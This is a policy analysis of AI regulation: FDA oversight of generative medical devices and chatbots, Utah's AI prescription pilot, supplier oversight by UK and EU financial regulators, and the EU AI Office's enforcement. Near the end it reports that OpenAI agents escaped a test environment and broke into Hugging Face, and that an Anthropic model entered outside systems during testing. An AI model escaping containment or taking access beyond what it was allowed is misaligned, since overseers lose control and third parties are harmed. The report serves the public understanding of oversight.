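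The FDA says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. It demanded similar care from Purolea, the drug maker it warned for relying on AI agents. But Athni points out that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to check Elsa's work, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may lose the skill to spot mistakes. New reviewers are especially at risk because they may never develop that skill.

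In December 2025 the FDA also gave staff access to AI agents for more complex work, including conducting premarket reviews, validating those reviews, and inspections. A model that helps write a review may repeat its mistakes when it helps check that review, so a person or a different model would be a better check.

The FDA could test Elsa much as it expects device makers to test their software. It could take old applications in which experienced reviewers found serious faults, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the faults Elsa found and how many it reported that did not exist. It could then give reviewers the same files with and without Elsa, to see whether the tool made their decisions better or only faster. The Mills Review has recommended that the FCA also use AI in its own supervision, and the FCA could run a similar test on past cases before relying on it.

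## When a general-purpose model gives medical advice

Elsa, the FDA's assistant for its own staff, runs on Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model that anyone can ask about a pain or a rash. The FDA does not check the answers Gemini gives the public, but a company that wanted to sell the same answers as a diagnosis would need to go to the FDA first.

### One model in two products

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a general chatbot that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. The chatbot replies that indigestion is the most likely cause and suggests waiting a few hours. Suppose also that another company has built the same model into an app called ChestCheck, which it advertises as a way to find out whether chest symptoms need hospital treatment. ChestCheck gives the man the same reply.

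If he is having a heart attack, the two replies are equally dangerous. But only ChestCheck is clearly a medical device, because its maker intends it for diagnosis. The chatbot's developer offers it for many uses, from recipes to computer code. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

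Because intended use depends partly on advertising, a developer that began promoting its chatbot for checking symptoms could turn part of it into a device without changing the model. Under the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), one product can combine device functions with other functions. The chatbot's other functions would not need review, but the agency may consider how they affect the safety of the device function.

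### The exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The table applies these criteria to ChestCheck and to an assistant that answers doctors' typed questions from clinical guidelines.

| Criterion | Doctors' assistant | ChestCheck |
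|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Met | Met if users only type |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines | Met | Met |
| It supports or advises a health care professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Met | Not met, because the user is a patient |
| It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they need not rely mainly on it | Met if it shows its sources and the doctor has time to check them | Not met |

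The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check the guideline the model cites, but may not have time to do so when treating a stroke.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options was generally a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense for language models, since adding worse alternatives to a good answer doesn't help. However, a doctor who sees only one option may be less likely to question it.

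### The exemption for wellness products

Software is also exempt if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA has a broader policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, which it also revised in January 2026. Wearable devices that estimate blood pressure or similar measures without piercing the skin can now qualify if their makers do not promote them for diagnosing or managing a disease. The devices may suggest that a user with an unusual reading see a professional.

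Six months earlier, the FDA had told Whoop that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. Under the new policy, the FDA gives more weight to what a company claims and less to what a customer will probably do with the estimate.

### Consumer health chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health, and that the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic added similar connections to Claude the same month.

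The exemptions cover only some of what people ask these products.

| Request | Does an exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Plan my sleep and exercise | Yes, the wellness exemption |
| Explain what a cholesterol test measures | Probably not needed, because general education is not diagnosis |
| Tell me whether the mole in this photograph is cancer | No: this is diagnosis from an image, for a patient |
| Tell me how much insulin to take tonight | No: this is advice on treatment, for a patient |

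A chatbot that answers the last two requests stays outside device law only because its developer does not offer it for that purpose. UpDoc's maker needed clearance for an app that adjusts insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. A general chatbot can answer a question about insulin doses without clearance or those limits.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in January that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. The agency does not appear to have sent a warning letter to any developer of a general-purpose chatbot over the chatbot's medical answers. There is a reasonable case for this restraint, since people have long looked up symptoms online, many have no doctor to ask, and reviewing every medical answer a chatbot could give would be impossible.

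The case is weaker for a product that asks for someone's medical records. A user who has uploaded ten years of test results will reasonably expect advice about their own health, whatever the terms of use say. The current line also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a maker that seeks clearance has to pay for studies, while a general chatbot can compete for the same patients without them. Authorised financial firms in the UK make the same complaint about AI assistants.

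### Utah's prescription pilot

US states license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, so they can act even where the FDA does not. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A state office can waive some Utah rules for companies that have an agreement with it to test AI.

The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions but excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone.

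That review would catch a frequent fault but could miss a rare one. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Doctronic also told the state that its treatment plans had matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

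Utah cannot waive federal law. Doctronic's system makes treatment decisions that no professional reviews, so it would be hard to fit into the decision support exemption. Doctronic's best argument is that renewing a prescription is medical practice, which states regulate. The FDA does not appear to have authorised the system or tried to stop it.

Other states have restricted medical AI. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide has to follow all these laws.

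### The FDA's risk grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions only give information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. In order of increasing independence, the others direct a person's action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

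In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares this with the standard way of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently a device acts, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes.

Here is how three products might fit.

| Product | What it does | Harm from a wrong output | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app that suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Directs action | Limited | Low |
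| ChestCheck | Directs action | Severe | High |
| A system that renews prescriptions without a doctor | Acts alone | Limited for a hay fever spray, severe for a blood thinner | Depends on the drug; very high for a blood thinner |

The first two placements follow the FDA's own examples, according to Innolitics. The agency also rates starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without a doctor as riskier than prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection.

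A product's place on the grid can shift during use. A conversation may begin with general facts about chest pain and end with an instruction to stay at home, so the FDA would consider how conversations are likely to develop. It also thinks the same output may be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, because the patient is less able to judge it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to check what their products tell people, even if they market the products as purely informational.

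The FDA would count unnecessary alarms as well as missed emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChestCheck about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency care. If it sent everyone to hospital, it would miss no emergencies but send 950 people there unnecessarily. A version that sent 48 of the 50 and 200 of the others would spare 750 people the trip but would miss two emergencies. These counts do not determine which version is better.

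The FDA also leaves larger questions open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The first question matters most for the general chatbot in the opening example, because if the chatbot is not a device, its place on the grid has no legal effect.

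### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

A manufacturer cannot test a generative device on everything people might type into it. The FDA has proposed an approach based on medical training, in which examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, and supervisors then watch the doctor work with patients.

A device would first be benchmarked on large sets of test questions and simulated conversations. Innolitics lists ten areas the FDA might include, depending on the device. They cover safety (such as recognising emergencies and refusing requests outside the device's purpose), clinical skill (such as asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses), and consistency across different patients and wordings. A device that carries out tasks would also have to show that it plans them safely and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

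Checking consistency requires repeated tests, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If ChestCheck failed to recommend an ambulance in 5% of identical conversations, a single test would miss the fault 95% of the time. Sixty tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five methods:

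- running the device on past patients' records;
- "shadow deployment", in which it processes live cases but nobody sees or uses its answers;
- conversations with actors playing patients;
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
- a prospective study with patients, which might be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the agency might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with an average clinician. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with what patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist. A device could do worse than a specialist and still help people who cannot see one.

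The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Two products built on the same model can perform very differently because each maker adds its own instructions, reference documents, safety filters and screen design. For example, if ChestCheck allowed only three questions before giving an answer, it might miss warning signs that the same model would find in a longer conversation. So a high score for the underlying model on medical exam questions would not be enough.

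A small sample of questions is a better test of a doctor than of a language model. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart case can almost certainly manage a simple one, but a language model may handle the hard case and then fail when someone rewords the easy one. Questions from public benchmarks may also have been in the model's training data, which would make its score misleadingly high. The FDA is considering letting independent organisations keep secret test sets to prevent this.

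Lenz thinks the two stages are mostly new names for checks that device makers already perform, and doubts the new terms will make things clearer. Lenz also sees a gap at an earlier step, because makers derive their pass marks from a device's design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

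The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. A maker might repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for changes in patients and data that could make the device less accurate. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and who would check those systems.

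Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, since it sells regulatory services to device makers and had proposed the same trade at an FDA meeting in 2024, but its argument has merit. Makers of generative devices can usually store every conversation, so they don't have to wait for a doctor to notice and report a fault.

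Even good monitoring takes time to detect a problem. Suppose clinicians review 200 random ChestCheck conversations a month, and 1% normally contain a serious error. If the maker investigates whenever they find six or more such conversations, false alarms will occur in fewer than 2% of months. If an update raises the error rate to 3%, the reviewers have only about a 55% chance of finding six or more in the first month. With 10,000 conversations a month, about 200 additional people would receive seriously wrong answers that month.

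The trade is therefore reasonable for the rash app but hard to defend for ChestCheck. It would also require the FDA to get performance data, which most makers do not yet have to collect, and act on it quickly. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

Many device makers build on a model from another company and may know little about its training data or known failures. The FDA cannot easily ask the model's developer for this information, because the developer is not the applicant. It suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to fill this gap.

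The developer would send a file of information about its model directly to the FDA, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then cite the file in its own application without seeing its contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to the maker of a drug capsule, which may want to keep its recipe from drug companies but can disclose it to the FDA.

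According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's design, training data sources, known failures, results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and safety measures. If 30 device makers used the same model, the developer would submit this information once, and reviewers would not have to piece it together from 30 incomplete accounts. A fault found in one device could also alert the FDA to a possible problem in the other 29.

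Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. A good file could not replace testing, but it could help a reviewer decide what to test.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business. The developer would have to trust the FDA with valuable secrets, and might worry that a written list of known failures would help someone sue it. Promising to give notice of updates could also slow its releases. Innolitics thinks some developers might take part to attract device makers as customers. That seems more likely for a smaller developer that specialises in health than for one with hundreds of millions of users.

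### When the developer changes the model

Suppose ChestCheck's maker obtains clearance using version A of a model it accesses over the internet. The model's developer later replaces it with version B, which is cheaper to run and better at most tasks but slightly more likely to reassure people. Patients are then using a version of the device that no reviewer has seen, even though ChestCheck's maker has changed nothing.

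A predetermined change control plan helps only partly, because a device maker can hardly describe in advance a change that another company has not announced. The maker could still specify the tests that any new version must pass, but it would first have to know that the model had changed. To detect changes, it could run the same test set every night and compare the results, as Innolitics proposed in 2024. A large change would show up quickly, but a small one could be hard to tell from the model's ordinary variation.

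A better approach is a contract that keeps the device on a fixed version of the model and requires the developer to give notice before withdrawing that version. A device maker could also run a model with openly available weights on its own computers, so that nobody else could change it. The device would perform somewhat worse if the best closed models were ahead, and old versions of both open and closed models eventually need replacing.

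The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the new version goes into use. Waiting for authorisation works only if the maker can keep the old version running. If the developer has already switched versions, the maker has to either offer an unreviewed device or stop offering the device.

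### The comments

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all responded.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using the grid to decide what evidence a maker needs but does not want it to become a new classification system. The Chamber asks the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and to publish worked examples because two companies could place the same product at different points on the grid. It also warns that if requirements jump sharply at some point, companies will design their products to stay just below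 it.

The Chamber disagrees with the FDA on two main points. It objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it, since a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that changes a dose. It also dislikes the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. The first objection is fair, but a patient using ChestCheck alone has less protection than a doctor using it. The second is largely about wording, because the FDA already intends to choose tests to suit each device's purpose.

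Provider groups are more concerned about who is responsible when a device fails. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Makers should be responsible for faults in the product, which a small clinic could not find. But a maker cannot see everything that happens in a hospital, such as whether staff have stopped checking the device's answers, so hospitals will have to do some of the monitoring.

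### Doubts about legal authority

The FDA deliberately left open whether it has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing law, but those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. This is a serious problem for the proposed trade, because if the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would lose protection without getting the monitoring meant to make up for it.

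Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and expect confusion between regulators. The more an FDA review resembles a medical licensing exam, the closer it comes to the states' work of licensing doctors. Utah's pilot shows how such confusion could arise, because the state is permitting a system that the FDA might regard as an unauthorised device.

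In January 2025, before the paper came out, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device makers' association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

New rules could take months or years, according to Covington. As with change control plans, the FDA may set policy through individual decisions before it issues any guidance. It also plans draft guidance on the evidence needed for generative AI that converses with people with mental disorders, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). But its device centre had issued only about 20 guidance documents so far in 2026, compared with an average of about 40 a year from 2022 to 2024.

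### Gottlieb's separate regime

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

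The idea suits a large teaching hospital, which treats the patients its model is for, can compare the model's advice with their outcomes, and can switch the model off the same day. A manufacturer selling to hundreds of hospitals would find all of this harder. The main difficulty would be deciding where the special treatment ends, for example when a teaching hospital shares its model with a small rural hospital that has no staff to monitor it.

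Gottlieb's plan would not cover a consumer chatbot, whose developer has no patients and usually doesn't learn what happened to the people the chatbot advised. Protection for the man with chest pain would still depend on how the FDA interprets the chatbot's intended use.

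## Ways to oversee a model used in many sectors

A developer whose model answers questions about chest pain may also supply it to banks and social networks. A fault in the model can then harm people in several regulators' sectors at the same time.

### One update, three products

Suppose one model runs three products in the UK: a bank's assistant for customers who are behind on their loans, a symptom checker like ChestCheck, and a chatbot that replies to posts on a social network. The developer replaces the model with a version trained to be more agreeable, and its average benchmark scores go up. But in each product, the share of seriously wrong responses rises from 4% to 6%. The bank's assistant more often confirms customers' mistaken belief that they cannot ask for lower payments, the symptom checker more often agrees with users that a pain is probably nothing, and the chatbot more often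 accepts requests for fake nude pictures.

| Product | Who has to report the problem | Who must answer the regulator's questions | Who can order a halt | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assistant | The bank tells the FCA, once it knows of a serious problem | The bank | The FCA can restrict the bank's use of the assistant | Whatever its contract requires |
| Symptom checker | The app's maker tells the MHRA, if it learns of a serious incident | Mainly the app's maker | The MHRA can take the app off the market | Whatever its contract requires |
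| Social network's chatbot | Nobody has to | The network, and others who seem to hold information Ofcom needs | Ofcom can require changes after an investigation, and a court can block the service | Whatever its contract requires |

Each regulator can act against the product it oversees, but none can simply order the developer to bring back the old version. If the bank switches off its assistant, the other two products are unaffected. Ofcom can probably question the developer, but it has no reason to until it suspects the model is the cause.

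The companies may not notice for some time either. Suppose each has staff check 400 conversations from before the update and 400 from after it. The expected number of serious errors rises from 16 to 24, and a standard statistical test would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a company would need to check about 1,900 conversations from each version.

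In the United States, the FDA would similarly depend on reports from the app's maker. A law described below might allow bank examiners to question the developer directly. No federal agency has a role like Ofcom's in online safety, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

### Duties passed on by contract

Regulators usually hold the deployer responsible and leave it to obtain what it needs from the developer. A bank might negotiate 30 days' notice of any update, the right to stay on the old version for six months, access to the developer's test results and a right to audit. It could then test the new version on its own customers' questions before switching.

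Regulators in every sector covered so far rely on this method, and it gives them someone to hold responsible. The FDA, for example, could warn Purolea without investigating any AI developer. A deployer also knows things the developer doesn't, such as the bank's actual policy on lower payments.

Oversight through contracts depends on each company's bargaining power. A large bank may get special terms, but a start-up with a symptom checker will probably have to accept the developer's standard ones. Also, if the bank buys its assistant from a software company that reaches the model through a cloud provider, notice of an update has to pass through both companies to reach the bank. And a breach of contract usually leads to a claim for money, which comes too late for someone whose heart attack the symptom checker missed.

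EU law replaces part of the contract with a legal duty. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document certain information and give it to the companies that build on them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), those companies also have a dedicated channel for reporting developers they think have broken the rules. The symptom checker's maker could use that channel without having negotiated for it. In the United States, the confidential files on foundation models that the FDA has proposed would serve some of the same purpose, but only for developers that volunteer.

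### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further and obtained direct powers over some suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if so many financial firms depend on it that its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in that system. The Treasury generally acts on the regulators' recommendation, and it expected to designate only a small number of suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024).

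The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, through their UK or European subsidiaries. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the four suppliers. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can gather information, assess how well the services would withstand a failure, and make and enforce rules for the suppliers. The suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for a failure.

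None of the four designated companies mainly develops AI models. According to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. The Treasury has not said that it rejected the idea, and further designations are possible. One plausible reason for the omission is that most uses of AI in UK finance were still of low importance in 2024. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and many banks use other developers' models through these companies' clouds. The regime may therefore already cover some of the computing that the models run on.

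Designating the developer in the example as a critical third party would have limited benefits. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. The updated model still runs and answers every question, so the regulators would first have to decide whether slightly worse answers count as a disruption. They could ask the developer for its test results, but any remedy would be for the banks. The symptom checker's patients would benefit only if the developer chose to fix the model for everyone.

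The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets up a similar system. Banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) use these registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider the damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.

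The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers, with 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). The rest are mostly data centre operators, network companies, consultancies and sellers of financial data or software. Some of the 19 build general-purpose models as part of a larger business, but specialist developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on the list.

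One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties if the supplier withholds information. The supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. This threat puts pressure on the supplier through its customers, much as the FCC's threat to Lingo did through other telephone companies.

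The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US bank regulators examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. They do not need to designate the supplier first. Congress had bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, and a developer could argue that the Act does not cover renting out a general-purpose model. No agency appears to have published findings from an examination of a model developer, but agencies normally keep such findings confidential.

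Credit unions usually cannot afford to develop AI themselves, so they buy models for loan decisions, customer support and other core work. Their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can ask a credit union how it manages a supplier but has no power to examine the supplier's service. Congress gave the NCUA that power temporarily before 2000 to deal with the Y2K computer problem, then let it lapse at the end of 2001. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting it permanently.

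The NCUA's chairman replied that the power to examine suppliers could reduce the quality and quantity of the services they offer to credit unions. The objection is rather weak, because suppliers have kept serving small banks under the same law for decades, though a supplier could still decide that a small credit union brings in too little business to justify an examination. Congress had not acted by February 2025.

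The GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was too limited, and contrasted it with the bank regulators' more detailed guidance. In March 2026 the NCUA pointed to a new web page of AI resources, but the GAO did not consider this enough. The following month the bank regulators replaced their guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, so it is now a less useful example to follow.

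### Cooperation among regulators

Regulators can also share what they know without any new powers. In the UK, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The members publish joint research and work plans. In April 2024 they began a year-long pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, in which a company whose product fell under more than one regulator's remit could ask all four a question and get a single informal answer.

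The forum has no legal powers. The MHRA is not a member, so the regulator of the symptom checker would have to hear about the bank's problem some other way. US financial regulators share information through an AI working group of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, according to the GAO, but the FDA does not take part in that council.

Cooperation could help most by letting regulators find faults earlier. If the three companies in the example counted errors in the same way and the regulators combined the results, the chance of detecting the increase from 4% to 6% would rise from about 25% to about 60%. With ten companies, it would be about 98%. The calculation assumes that every product gets worse by the same amount. It also depends on companies counting errors in the same way, which they would not do unless someone told them how.

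The law also bars the FCA and Ofcom from sharing confidential information about a company, except in circumstances that Parliament has specified. Even if all three regulators traced the fault to the same update, they would have to persuade the developer to fix it or threaten action against the three companies that use the model.

### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to directly enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. All of them must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also report serious incidents to the Office and assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons.

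Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office can use in turn:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it.

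Before the last step, a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Detailed rules on how the Office evaluates models and conducts cases came into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

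The AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Even so, it quickly used the first of those powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

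The first real test concerns incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

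In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened them, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. One obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers the incidents because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Office can supervise a model once it is on the market but has little authority over it before release, when its developer knows least about it.

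The AI Office is also small. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter in November, groups including Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example by verifying how much computing power a developer used. The Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model or imposed a fine.

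If the three products were on sale in the EU, the AI Office could ask the developer what it changed, what its tests showed and which other companies had complained. No British regulator can do this. The AI Office would have more trouble ordering the developer to withdraw the update. The duties on systemic risk concern large-scale harm, and a rise from 4% to 6% in wrong answers about loan payments probably would not qualify. The developer would have to report a death linked to the symptom checker only if it learned of the death and connected it to the model.

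Of the three products, the Office has the most authority over the social network's chatbot. It enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems built into very large platforms, and the bans now cover nudification tools. National authorities would handle the bank's assistant and the symptom checker, so both would still need their own regulators even with a central body.

### Government access before release

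The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but the government now has access to some models before their public release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

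The order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. A commentator in Just Security argues that the president would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress to create a licence. Lawyers also disagree about whether the constitutional protection of free speech would allow the government to license a language model.

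It soon became doubtful that this oversight was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it.

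Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after the model was in use. The government can reply that it had to act on the risk it saw with the powers it had, which may justify one emergency decision but does not explain why developers and the public cannot read the framework that followed. When the FDA rejects a device maker's application, the company knows which standard it failed to meet.

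The order would probably do nothing about the update in the example. It mainly addresses cybersecurity, so government testers would check whether a model can break into computer systems. A model could pass every such test and still give a man with chest pain the advice to wait a few hours. Testers with access before release could in principle check medical and financial answers too, but they would need specialists from the FDA and the bank regulators to tell them which answers are dangerous.

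### Sector regulators or a central body

The idea of one regulator for all algorithms is older than today's language models. In his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and review the most dangerous before sale. He thought courts and scattered regulators would struggle with systems whose failures are hard to predict or explain. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Mike Posner of NYU Stern had proposed something similar. The White House dropped the vetting idea before the president signed his executive order in June.

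Wang and colleagues make the main case for sector regulators, arguing that regulators should focus on how people use a model. The UK government took a similar view in 2023, when it decided to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. A sector regulator knows which errors matter. An error rate of 6% might be acceptable in an assistant that recommends recipes, but not in one that decides whether chest pain is an emergency. A sector regulator can also test the finished product with its real instructions and users, as the FDA plans to do with generative devices.

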